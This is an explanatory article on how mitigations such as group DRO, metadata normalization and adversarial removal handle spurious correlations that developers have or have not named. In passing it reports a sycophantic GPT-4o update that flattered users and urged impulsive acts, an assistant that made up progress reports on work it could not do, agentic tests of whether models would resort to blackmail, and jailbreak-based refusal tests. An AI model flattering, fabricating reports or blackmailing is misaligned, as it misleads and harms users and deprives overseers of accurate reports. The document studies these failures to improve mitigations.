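# Mitigations that only work on failures someone has already named

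## What it means for a failure to be named before it is fixed

A machine-learning model can score well on average and still fail systematically on certain kinds of input. Developers try to correct such failures with mitigations, by changing the training data, the training objective, or the rule for choosing among finished models. Many mitigations begin with a description of the failure. Someone notices that an image classifier fails on a certain kind of picture, or that a chatbot flatters its users, and then labels examples of the failure, writes a rule against it or builds a test for it. A named failure is one that the developers had described, labelled or built a test for before they applied the mitigation. An unnamed failure is one that no label, tuning criterion or training example referred to at that time.

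Nobody has a complete list of the ways a model can fail, so it matters whether a correction for named failures also helps with unnamed ones. This is difficult to test, even with a small collection of bird photographs.

### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built an image dataset called Waterbirds, which has since become a common testing ground for misleading correlations. The task is to say whether a photograph shows a waterbird, such as a gull or a pelican, or a landbird. They cut each bird out of its original photograph and pasted it onto a new background: an ocean or a lake for water, a bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. In the training set they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation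 Sensitivity at Convergence*, gives the full count:

| Bird | Background | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbird | Water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbird | Water | 1,057 | 22.0% |

Each row is a group, a subset of the data defined by a label (the bird) and an attribute (the background). The background predicts the label in the training data but not in general, since gulls also stand in car parks. This kind of link is called a spurious correlation, or shortcut.

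A classifier could ignore the bird entirely, answer "waterbird" whenever it detected water, and be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. It would be wrong on all 56 waterbirds on land. Ordinary training does little to rule this out. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the standard procedure, looks for the model f that minimizes the average loss over all n examples,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

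where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its correct label and ℓ a penalty for a wrong or unsure answer. Every image counts equally, so the 56 exceptions carry about 1.2% of the weight. A large network can eventually fit them too. But as Kumar explains, it does so by memorizing individual pictures, while one shared rule about backgrounds takes care of the rest. Memorizing 56 pictures does nothing for the fifty-seventh.

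For this reason researchers report worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any group in a list. The background-only classifier has an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero. Somebody has to write the list before worst-group accuracy can be computed. Waterbirds has four groups because Sagawa and colleagues crossed bird type with background. If a model failed on birds that face left, the failure would show up only as a slightly lower score in all four groups.

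Developers usually use a training set to fit the model's parameters, a validation set to tune settings and choose between models, and a test set to take the final measure of how well the model generalizes, as Won et al. (2025) explain in *SpurBreast*, a dataset of breast scans with deliberately planted correlations. Waterbirds has 1,199 validation images and 5,794 test images. In both sets, Sagawa and colleagues spread each type of bird evenly over the two backgrounds, which they stress is unusual. A developer would normally set aside a random sample of the skewed data, and a sample of 1,199 would contain about 14 waterbirds on land, too few to measure anything well.

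The usual situation is worse, because nobody knows to count the waterbirds on land. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that validation and test data often contain the same misleading correlation as the training data. The model then scores well through tuning, selection and final evaluation, and its accuracy drops only when someone uses it on data from elsewhere.

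### Three places where a name can enter

The most obvious place to name a failure is in the training data. Label-dependent methods need the group or the unwanted attribute marked on every training example. One of them is Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds. It trains the model to do better on whichever listed group it handles worst. The labels cost money, but knowing which attribute to label is harder. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, observe that side information such as the hospital or the device behind a medical image may be plentiful, while it stays unclear how to use it to divide the data. A hospital's records could supply hundreds of attributes, and someone names the failure by choosing which one to correct for.

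A method that doesn't need a named failure in training may still need one for tuning and model selection, where the dependence is much easier to overlook. Label-free methods don't use group labels on the training examples, but someone still has to choose their settings. The method in *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains a first model, collects the examples it gets wrong, and gives them more weight in training a second. Liu and colleagues choose how long to train the first model and how much more weight to give the errors by trying values and keeping those with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. To measure that accuracy, someone must have labelled the background in the validation images, and therefore must already have suspected that the background was a problem. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the practitioner has to be aware of the spurious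 correlation and define the groups accordingly. Kumar makes the same criticism of methods that intervene early in training, since developers usually use group-labelled validation data to choose when to intervene.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, distinguish three situations, in which developers know the attributes in both the training and validation data, only in the validation data, or in neither. They regard the last as the hardest and most realistic. In that situation, developers can select a model by its accuracy on the worst class (for example, waterbirds as a whole), which requires only the ordinary labels.

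Even this division misses some of the ways that knowledge of a failure can enter a method. If someone has balanced a validation set, the failure has already been named, even if the set has no group labels, because whoever evened out the backgrounds knew that backgrounds were the problem. Design choices can also rely on such knowledge. Kumar's own method uses no group labels at any stage. It blurs each training image and checks whether the trained model's answer changes. But Kumar splits the images within each class, rather than across classes, because that matches how the benchmarks define their groups. This is a much weaker hint than a label, but it is still knowledge about the form the failure takes, which a developer facing an unknown failure would not have.

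The last place a failure can be named is the final test. A name that appears only there doesn't help the mitigation, provided the researchers run the test once. If they run it on ten versions of their method and publish the best, they have effectively used the test as a validation set. A held-out test plays no part in training or in choosing the method.

Waterbirds cannot supply a fully unnamed failure, because its makers deliberately edited the correlation into the images and everyone who has used the dataset since has known about it. Researchers can test a method without giving it the labels, but they still know what the failure is.

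### What plays the part of a group label in a language model

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the stages that follow. In supervised fine-tuning, the developers train the model on good responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the developers update the model to make the higher-rated ones more likely. The signals may reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it agrees with the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. Alignment training is supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning meant to make the model behave as its developers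 intend.

Here, other things do the job of a column marked "land" or "water". One is a list of bad behaviours, which developers use to decide what examples to write and what to penalize. Another is a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) combines the two in a benchmark with thirteen categories of forbidden content, from harassment to instructions for self-harm. A written rule, like those in the Model Spec, can also do the job. Each of these can enter at any of the three places. A company might use a benchmark to supply the reward in training, to choose which candidate model to release, or only to produce a figure for the final report.

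A failure can be named in one place and missing from another. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic: it flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's rulebook for its models, the Model Spec, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Yet no test in the release process tracked it, and nobody had asked the people who tried the model by hand to look for it. Some of them reported that something felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because its other tests looked good, then began to withdraw it within days. Sycophancy was a named failure, but it was named in the Model Spec and not in the tests that informed the release, so it matters where a failure is named as well as whether it is.

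### Four kinds of test

Developers who want to know how broadly a mitigation works can most easily test it on new instances of the named failure. The Waterbirds test set, for example, contains new pictures of waterbirds on land, but they were made by the same cutting and pasting as the training pictures and fall into the same four groups. A good score shows that the model did not merely memorize its training pictures.

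A more demanding test keeps the failure and changes the format or setting. The land backgrounds in Waterbirds are all forests. If the gull is shown in a car park instead, a model that relies on backgrounds has the same fault, but the background is one it did not train on. Yang and colleagues call this attribute generalization, when a value of an attribute appears in the test but never in training. For language models, OpenAI takes prompts from its existing refusal tests and inserts a known jailbreak, a wording that people use to get round a model's refusals, so the forbidden content stays the same but the wording around it changes. A larger change is to move the model from chat to work as an agent, as in the tests of whether Anthropic's Claude models would resort to blackmail. Tests that differ in kind from the training data like this are called out-of-distribution.

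Developers can also test for a known failure that they did not train on. Delzer and Bender recall a classifier that recognized horses by a copyright tag in the picture. Developers could correct a bird classifier's reliance on backgrounds only, then test whether it relies on copyright tags. Or they could train a language model only on examples of admitting mistakes, then run an existing benchmark for flattery. This is as close as developers can get to testing for an unnamed failure in advance, and a good result is evidence that the mitigation works on failures it did not target.

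Testing on an extra failure still gives indirect evidence, because somebody picked that failure from the known ones, and knowing about it may have shaped the method or the choice of which version to keep. The known failures are also not a random sample. They are the ones someone managed to notice and describe, and they may resemble one another more than they resemble undiscovered ones.

The remaining failures are those that people discover only after training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless one. After the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in tone, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins in its answers asked colleagues to count them. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. No benchmark score had dropped, and nobody had listed mentions of goblins as a failure to check for. OpenAI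 later traced the habit to a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality, which tended to score answers higher when they mentioned such creatures, and found that the habit had spread to conversations without that personality. Delzer and Bender cite a more serious example from image classification, in which a model for detecting pneumonia relied on hospital-specific markers in the X-rays instead of the state of the lungs.

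To test for a failure, someone must choose the inputs and decide what counts as failing, which names the failure. Every test that exists when developers apply a mitigation is therefore, almost by definition, a test for a named failure. A failure that was unnamed at that moment can be tested directly only later, once someone has run into it. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, writes that such "unknown unknowns" inevitably appear only when models meet the full range of real use. Sheahan's method speeds up the discovery, but the discovery still happens after release. Judge models read past conversations in which the user's mood got worse and work out what the assistant did wrong, without a list of faults to look for.

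Sheahan's examples also raise the question of how specific a name has to be. In one of them, the assistant promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and then made up progress reports. The Model Spec already had a rule against lying, but that rule named this failure only in a loose sense. By that standard, a rule like "behave well" would name every failure, and the distinction would be useless. On a stricter reading, a failure is named only if a label, a tuning criterion or a training example referred to the failure itself. Some cases will still be borderline, and the most important is a broad rule that developers actually train on.

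A retrospective test runs a new benchmark on an old model. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot and for signs of psychosis or mania, and ran them on the August version of GPT-5, which had come out before the tests existed. That model scored 0.273 out of 1 on the mental health test. OpenAI had built the tests around cases where its models were already giving poor answers, so a low score was likely and is weak evidence of how often the problem came up. The failure was also partly known before the tests, since OpenAI had written at GPT-5's launch that it was working on better benchmarks for emotional distress.

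Once a failure has been named, it stays named. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* announced that the company was adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests. Both can still be used to test, in retrospect, how the August model handles unnamed failures. For every later model they are named failures, so anyone who wants to test unnamed ones has to wait for another unexpected failure.

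Judging a mitigation by the failures people discover later is also biased, and will make almost any mitigation look worse than it was. People discover the failures it let through, but those it prevented never turn up in use, so nobody writes tests for them. The remedy is to run the new test on a second model as well, one that had the same training without the mitigation, if anyone has kept one.

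## Group DRO: training for the worst of the listed groups

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) is a label-dependent method that trains for the worst of the listed groups. Earlier researchers had proposed the idea, but it became a standard baseline after Sagawa and colleagues got it to work on large neural networks.

### The objective and the algorithm

Where ordinary training averages the loss over all examples, group DRO averages it within each group and minimizes the largest of those averages:

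min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ), summing over the examples i in group g.

Here θ denotes the model's parameters and n_g the number of examples in group g. Waterbirds has four groups, so there are four average losses. If the 56 waterbirds on land have the highest average loss, that average alone determines the objective, and the 3,498 landbirds on land don't affect it until their average becomes the highest.

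If a model's loss on the worst group is at most L, its loss is at most L on any mix of the same groups, in any proportions, because an average can't exceed its largest term. A model trained with group DRO should therefore cope with a place where most waterbirds stand on land.

A maximum is awkward to optimize directly, since the worst group can change from one step to the next. Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight q_g instead, with the weights adding up to 1, and let the training procedure adjust the weights and the model in turn:

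1. Choose starting weights, for example ¼ for each of four groups.
2. Pick a group at random, with equal chances for all, and draw one training example from it.
3. Compute the model's loss ℓ on that example and multiply the group's weight by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q is a small step size.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Move the model's parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on this example, scaling the step by the group's weight q_g.
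6. Go back to step 2.

Suppose η_q is 0.1 and the model has a loss of 2 on a waterbird on land. The group's weight goes from 0.25 to 0.25 × e^0.2, or 0.305. After the division, it is 0.29 and the other three weights are 0.24 each. If the model kept making the same mistake and had almost no loss on the other groups, ten such draws would bring the group's weight to 0.71. As the model improves on the group, the group's weight stops growing and another group's weight can catch up.

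An earlier version of the algorithm picked the worst group at each iteration, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable. They proved that the gradual version converges when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima). It also worked well on neural networks, whose loss is not convex, and took less than 5% longer per pass through the data than ordinary training. The finished model receives only the image, so nobody needs group labels once it is in use.

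### Why it fails in a network that fits every example

With the usual training settings, group DRO did little when Sagawa and colleagues tried it on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. In CelebA, the task is to determine whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, so gender becomes a shortcut. In MultiNLI, the task is to determine whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. Words like "never" are common in the contradictory pairs, so a model can rely on them.

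On the worst group, group DRO did no better than ordinary training on CelebA, where both scored 41.1%, and only slightly better on MultiNLI, where it scored 66.4% and ordinary training scored 65.7%. Waterbirds was a partial exception, with group DRO scoring 76.9% and ordinary training 60.0%.

Once a large network has memorized the rare examples along with the rest, its training loss is close to zero in every group. A model that nearly minimizes the average loss therefore nearly minimizes the worst group's loss too, which leaves the algorithm nothing to correct, because the poor results appear only on new images.

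Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that group weights do not affect where training ends if a linear model has more parameters than training examples and is trained to zero error. Each gradient step adds multiples of the training inputs to the parameters, and the group weights change only the size of those multiples. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one combination of them, added to a given starting point, gets every training answer right. Training that reaches zero error therefore ends at that combination, whatever the weights were. Zhai and colleagues extended the result to very wide neural networks. *Contextures* (2025) restates the argument and adds that deleting examples, unlike reweighting them, would change where training ends.

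Experiments on network size support the same conclusion. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks of different widths on CelebA, giving every group the same total weight (*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, 2020). The narrowest network could not fit all the training data and was wrong on 25.6% of the worst group's test images. The networks that fit all the training data were wrong on more than 60%. Throwing away most of the majority-group images helped the large networks much more than reweighting did.

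So the fix is to stop the network from fitting every training example. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues did this in two ways. First, they strengthened the ℓ₂ penalty, a term λ‖θ‖² in the loss that discourages large parameters, by raising λ from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. Second, they stopped training early, after a single pass through the data for the image models.

A model held back like this has to get some training examples wrong, and the training objective determines which ones. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ordinary training did poorly on the rare birds, and accuracy on the worst group fell to 35.7% even on the training images and 21.3% on the test images. Group DRO reached 97.5% in training and 84.6% in testing. Regularization alone made the problem worse and group DRO alone did little, but they worked well together.

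Accuracy still fell more between training and testing in the small groups than in the large ones. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, it dropped by 15.4 points in the smallest group and by 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group. With C = 2, the value that did best in validation, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the landbirds on land, so training keeps prioritizing the small group after its training loss has fallen below the others'. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

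In the main comparison, each method's penalty and stopping point could be chosen by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The figures are test accuracies in percent.

| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, equal group weights | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 | 97.0 | 93.5 |
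| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 | 94.9 | 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 81.4 |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 28, 41 and 11 points and lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4 points. Giving each group the same fixed weight did nearly as well on the image datasets but failed on MultiNLI, where some groups are harder to fit than others. Group DRO relies on the list of groups both in its training objective and in the choice of penalty, stopping point and C.

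### A worked example with two cues

The guarantee covers mixtures of the listed groups and nothing else. A small invented case shows how badly that can turn out.

Suppose half the pictures in a collection show waterbirds and half show landbirds, and a classifier can use three clues. The background points to the right answer in 95% of pictures, a photographer's watermark in 90%, and the bird's shape, which is often blurred, in 80%. The clues are independent given the label, so for either kind of bird, a misleading background makes a misleading watermark no more likely. The developers know about the background, but nobody has noticed the watermark.

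A clue that is right with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p) in favour of the answer it points to. The odds here are 19 for the background, 9 for the watermark and 4 for the shape, and their natural logarithms, the log-odds, are 2.94, 2.20 and 1.39. Because the clues are independent given the label and the two labels are equally common, the best ordinary classifier adds the log-odds on each side and picks the label with the larger total.

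The best ordinary classifier is a majority vote, because any two clues outweigh the third. The closest case is the watermark and shape against the background, at about 3.6 to 2.94. When the background misleads, the classifier is right only if the watermark and shape are both right, which happens in 0.90 × 0.80 = 72% of cases. When the watermark misleads, the background and shape must both be right, which happens in 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of cases.

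Now the developers list four groups, waterbirds and landbirds on water and on land, and apply group DRO. The groups where the background misleads have the higher loss, so their weights rise and the background becomes less informative in the weighted data. Once those groups hold more than 31% of the weight, the background's log-odds fall below 0.81, and background and shape together can no longer outweigh the watermark. The weights stop changing when all four groups have equal weight. The background is then right half the time, so its log-odds are 0.

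That leaves the watermark at 2.20 and the shape at 1.39. Because the watermark's value is larger, the classifier follows the watermark whenever the two disagree. It correctly classifies 90% of the pictures in each listed group, but none of the pictures where the watermark points to the wrong class.

No model can have a lower loss in its worst group, which is the objective the developers chose. This model has the lowest possible average loss when the four groups count equally, and its loss is the same in all four, so its worst-group loss equals that average. Any other model's average is at least as high, and its worst-group loss can't be below its own average.

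| Pictures | Ordinary classifier | Group DRO, background listed | Group DRO, both cues listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background misleads | 72% | 90% | 80% |
| Watermark misleads | 76% | 0% | 80% |
| All pictures | 96.7% | 90% | 80% |

The developers would see worst-group accuracy rise from 72% to 90% and reasonably call it a success. But before group DRO, the background and the shape together usually outweighed the watermark when it was wrong. Group DRO removed the background's influence, leaving only the shape to counter the watermark. If the developers had listed the watermark too, the classifier would have ignored both the background and the watermark and used the shape, with 80% accuracy everywhere.

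The collapse happens only if the unnamed cue predicts the label better than the real feature does. If the bird's shape predicted the label correctly 95% of the time, a model trained with group DRO would rely on shape instead, and its accuracy where the watermark misleads would rise from 90% to 95%. So correcting for a listed cue can help or hurt with an unlisted one, and developers can't tell which without knowing the unlisted cue. In experiments on images with two planted cues, *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) likewise found that robustness to one did not ensure robustness to both.

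An unlisted change can also happen inside a listed group. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, rearranged CelebA so that blond men, a listed group, never wore glasses in the training set and always wore them in the test set. Group DRO, whose listed groups did not account for glasses, had a worst-group accuracy of 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the usual split. The result shows that group DRO's guarantee does not cover changes of this kind. It does not show that group DRO made the model worse, because Jo and colleagues did not report ordinary training on the rearranged data.

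Their remedy keeps the listed groups but also guards against shifts within each one. Before each update, the algorithm shifts the network's internal representation of the image in whichever direction raises the loss, up to a limit that is larger for smaller groups. This raised the worst group's accuracy to 72.1%, recovering a little under half of the lost accuracy without requiring anyone to name glasses.

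### When a list is good enough

Group DRO still performs well for groups that are on the list. In a comparison by Jo and colleagues, the newer label-dependent methods, including their own, beat it by less than two points on the usual versions of Waterbirds and CelebA.

The list doesn't have to be exact either, and a developer who suspects roughly the right attribute gets most of the benefit. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment without the gender labels, using a label for wearing lipstick and four irrelevant attributes, such as having an oval face, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the gender labels and 37.8% for ordinary training with the same penalty.

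Anyone can also check a list of groups by computing the model's accuracy on each one, and can object that a group is missing. For some harms, the list exists before the model does. Anti-discrimination law lists attributes such as race and sex, so a lender or employer that has to treat those groups fairly doesn't need to discover them. Hospitals likewise know that their scanners differ. In such cases, letting the developers decide what the method protects is an advantage.

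Developers may know which attribute matters but still lack labels for it. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022) point out that people may decline to state their race or gender, and that a medical category such as lung cancer can contain unlabeled subtypes. Guessing the missing labels could expose what people chose to withhold. Lokhande and colleagues instead train against the worst assignment of the missing labels that fits the known size of each group. Where labels are available but expensive, developers can use fewer of them. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) trained most of the network normally and applied group DRO only to its last layer. With labels on a fraction of the data, they came close to the performance of the full method.

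Software has not solved the labelling problem. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain group labels with a tool that clusters images by the parts the model relied on. On a version of CelebA where gender was the misleading cue, the tool often sorted the images by background colour. On microscope images of tissue, where the cue was a colour tint that differed between hospitals, it picked out a black bar covering part of a few images. These may well have been real shortcuts, but nobody had labels to test them.

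Even with correct labels, a group can be too small for group DRO to help much. Delzer and Bender gave the method eight training images and two validation images from each rare group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 9.2% to 53.9% on one version of the tissue images, but only from 38.2% to 39.4% on one version of the blond-hair task, and it fell from 7.3% to 4.8% on a smile-detection task. This test was harsher than the original one because they applied group DRO to networks that had already finished ordinary training, most of which had fit every training image. Still, a hospital with only a few unusual scans would be in a similar position.

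### Group DRO beyond image classification

*CTC-DRO* (2025) applies group DRO to speech recognition, where the groups are languages instead of pairs of a label and a background. In one set of languages, the ordinary model had a character error rate of 66.9% on Cantonese, its worst language. Plain group DRO raised this to 105.4% (the rate can pass 100% because inserted characters count as errors). Group DRO gives more weight to groups with high loss, but a group's loss can be high for reasons other than poor performance, such as longer recordings. The modified method matches the groups for length when it computes their losses and smooths the maximization, and its training was more stable.

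Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, form groups without a written list. They train language models on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning and group the problems by how often the model currently solves them in eight attempts. These groups take the place of backgrounds. The algorithm gives more weight to groups with a high average loss, and problems change groups as the model improves. On three sizes of the Qwen3 model, the share of test problems solved at least once in eight attempts was 9% to 13% higher, in relative terms, than with the same training without group weights.

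The method can find weaknesses that its developers never described, because nobody has to specify what makes a problem hard. But it finds them through a checker that marks each answer right or wrong. If a model reached correct answers by unsound reasoning, those problems would fall into the easy groups, and the algorithm would do nothing to correct the reasoning.

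## Removing a recorded attribute from a model's features

Group DRO uses a recorded attribute to decide how much each training example counts. Developers who know which hospital each scan came from can also try to remove that information from the model's features. These are the numbers that a neural network computes from an image or a text and then uses to compute its answer. If the features held no information about the hospital, the answer could not depend on it.

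### Metadata normalization

Statisticians have long adjusted for nuisance variables by regressing them out, and Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Metadata Normalization*, built this step into a neural network. Metadata here means recorded facts about an example other than the input and the label, such as a patient's age or the scanner. Take one feature and write its values on all N training examples as a column f. Write the metadata as a matrix M, with a row for each example and a column for each recorded variable. The linear model is

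f = Mβ + r,

where Mβ is the part of the feature that the metadata can predict and r is the rest. The least-squares solution for the coefficients is

β = (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀf.

A metadata normalization layer subtracts Mβ from each feature and passes only the residual r to the next layer. Developers can insert such layers at several depths in the network.

This causes trouble if the metadata are related to the label. Suppose hospital A treats sicker patients and the feature measures real damage from the disease. The feature is then higher at hospital A on average, and the regression puts the whole difference down to the hospital. Subtracting it throws away part of the disease signal. During training, Lu and colleagues therefore add the label y to M as an extra column,

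f = Mβ_M + yβ_y + r′,

and subtract only Mβ_M, which now reflects roughly how the hospitals differ among patients with the same diagnosis. Nobody needs the diagnosis of a new patient, because the layer never subtracts the label's part. But someone does have to record the hospital for every new scan, whereas a model trained with group DRO needs only the image.

Leaving the label out of the regression that removes an attribute can even make the attribute easier to detect. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used features that pretrained models had computed from chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, which doctors use to treat one. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. Leakage was measured by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random patient with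 a tube above a random patient without one, so 0.5 is guessing. After a regression that ignored the diagnosis, a small neural network's AUROC for detecting tubes among patients with the same diagnosis rose by 0.066 to 0.142, depending on the pretrained model. The regression had subtracted too much from the features of every patient with a tube, and the excess made those patients identifiable.

Another problem is that small batches make β hard to estimate. The right β depends on the whole training set, but networks train on a few examples at a time and their features change after every update. Lu and colleagues compute (MᵀM)⁻¹ once, since the metadata stay fixed, and estimate Mᵀf from the current batch. If a batch has 20 scans from three hospitals, a few unusual scans can shift β a lot. The layer then subtracts the wrong amount, and the error changes at each step.

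The effect is visible in a test by Lu and colleagues, who made two groups of 1,000 artificial images containing blurred spots. Two of the spots carried the real signal, with a strength between 1 and 4 in one group and between 3 and 6 in the other. The strength of another spot followed the same ranges and served as the metadata. A strength between 3 and 4 fits either group, and a third of the images fall in that range. A model using only the real signal has to guess on that third, so it can be right at most 2/3 + 1/6 = 83.3% of the time. If it also uses the metadata spot, it has to guess only when both strengths fall between 3 and 4, which happens in one image in nine, so it can reach 94.4%.

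The ordinary network scored 94.1%. With metadata normalization throughout the network, accuracy was 83.4% when each batch held all 2,000 images in the dataset. At 200 images per batch it was 89.5%, so the network was still using the metadata. A lower score counts as success here, but Lu and colleagues could recognize that success only because they had planted the metadata themselves and could calculate the highest accuracy possible without it.

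In their medical test, the network had to use brain scans from three research programmes to sort people into four groups: healthy, mild cognitive impairment, HIV, and a cognitive disorder caused by HIV. One programme had no HIV patients, so a scan's programme gave a clue to the diagnosis. Lu and colleagues used the programme as metadata and measured accuracy on patients from one programme. The table compares a network without normalization, one with batch normalization (a standard layer that rescales features without using metadata) and one with metadata normalization.

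| Patients correctly classified | No normalization | Batch normalization | Metadata normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 8.3% | 9.6% | 41.7% |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 37.8% | 54.6% | 73.7% |
| HIV | 63.0% | 62.2% | 32.4% |
| HIV-related cognitive disorder | 42.1% | 55.9% | 42.0% |
| Average of the four | 37.8% | 45.6% | 47.5% |

The features' dependence on the origin of the scan fell from 0.30 with batch normalization to 0.06, on a scale where 0 means independence. But average accuracy rose by only two points, and the number of HIV patients correctly classified fell from about 23 of 37 to 12. The network with batch normalization correctly classified fewer than a tenth of the healthy people, so it was probably labeling many of them ill, and the same tendency may explain some of its success with HIV patients.

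Vento, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Penalty Approach for Normalizing Feature Distributions to Build Confounder-Free Models*, dealt with the batch problem by making β trainable, like the network's own weights. If φ stands for the layers before the subtraction and ψ for those after it, training minimizes

L(ψ(φ(X) − Mβ), y) + λ‖φ(X) − Mβ‖².

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, and the second is a penalty that pulls β towards the least-squares solution. The algorithm alternates between moving β a small step to reduce the penalty, with the network held fixed, and updating the network on the classification loss, with β held fixed. β carries over from batch to batch, so no single batch determines it.

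On the artificial images, this version gave similar results at every batch size. On the brain scans, with age and sex added to the metadata and 20 scans per batch, average accuracy was 51.3%, compared with 41.2% for the original layer. At three of the four batch sizes, the model's outputs correlated more strongly with the scan's origin under this version than under the original layer, though much less than in an ordinary network, so cleaner features do not explain the gain.

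### Training against a second network

Regression removes only linear relations, at least within a single layer. Adversarial removal has no such restriction in principle. An encoder turns the input into features, a classifier uses them for the task, and a second network, the adversary, tries to predict the unwanted attribute from the same features. The adversary trains to reduce its own error. The encoder and classifier train to minimize

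L(task) − λL(adversary),

so the encoder benefits when the adversary does badly. (In adversarial training against attacks, which is a separate technique, the adversary changes the model's inputs.)

Developers usually implement this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass. In the backward pass, it multiplies the gradient of the adversary's error by −λ before passing it to the encoder. Training therefore adjusts the adversary's weights to predict the attribute better and the encoder's weights to make that prediction harder.

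Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether the attribute was gone. In one experiment, the model judged whether a tweet was positive or negative, and the attribute to remove was the writer's race, estimated from dialect and location. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. When they trained the encoder without an adversary, a classifier trained on the finished features recovered race with 64.5% accuracy. When they trained it with an adversary, the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, which looks like complete removal. They then froze the encoder and trained a new network of the same design as the adversary on the same examples, and it recovered race with 56.0% accuracy. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, accuracy was 59.7%.

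The result was the same in all four combinations of task and attribute tested. The adversary ended up near 50%, while a fresh classifier reached between 56.0% and 63.1%. The fresh classifier's task is easier because the encoder is now fixed, whereas during training the encoder kept changing to evade the adversary.

Stronger adversaries helped somewhat. With five adversaries at once, recovery of race fell to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn the main task. Elazar and Goldberg also found that fresh classifiers could recover the attributes from the training examples, so the leak was not limited to unseen text. Part of the leak seems to come from rare words, which may strongly indicate a group but appear too few times in training for the encoder to learn to hide them.

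Vento and colleagues ran an adversarial method on their brain scans, with similar trade-offs. At 20 scans per batch, it removed more of the link to the scan's origin than either kind of metadata normalization. The correlation with age fell only from 0.431 to 0.408, but average accuracy dropped to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four groups.

### What linear erasure guarantees

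For some methods, one can prove that a certain kind of classifier cannot recover the removed attribute from the features. What the proof covers matters, as early work on word embeddings showed. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts are close together. A well-known method from 2016 took the difference between "he" and "she" as a gender direction and set every supposedly neutral word's component along it to zero, which eliminated the bias as measured along that direction.

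Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, took the 500 words that leaned most towards "he" before the edit and the 500 that leaned most towards "she", and clustered them into two groups by their edited embeddings. The clusters matched the original leaning for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the leaning of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "teacher". The edit had removed the gender direction but left most of the distances between words unchanged.

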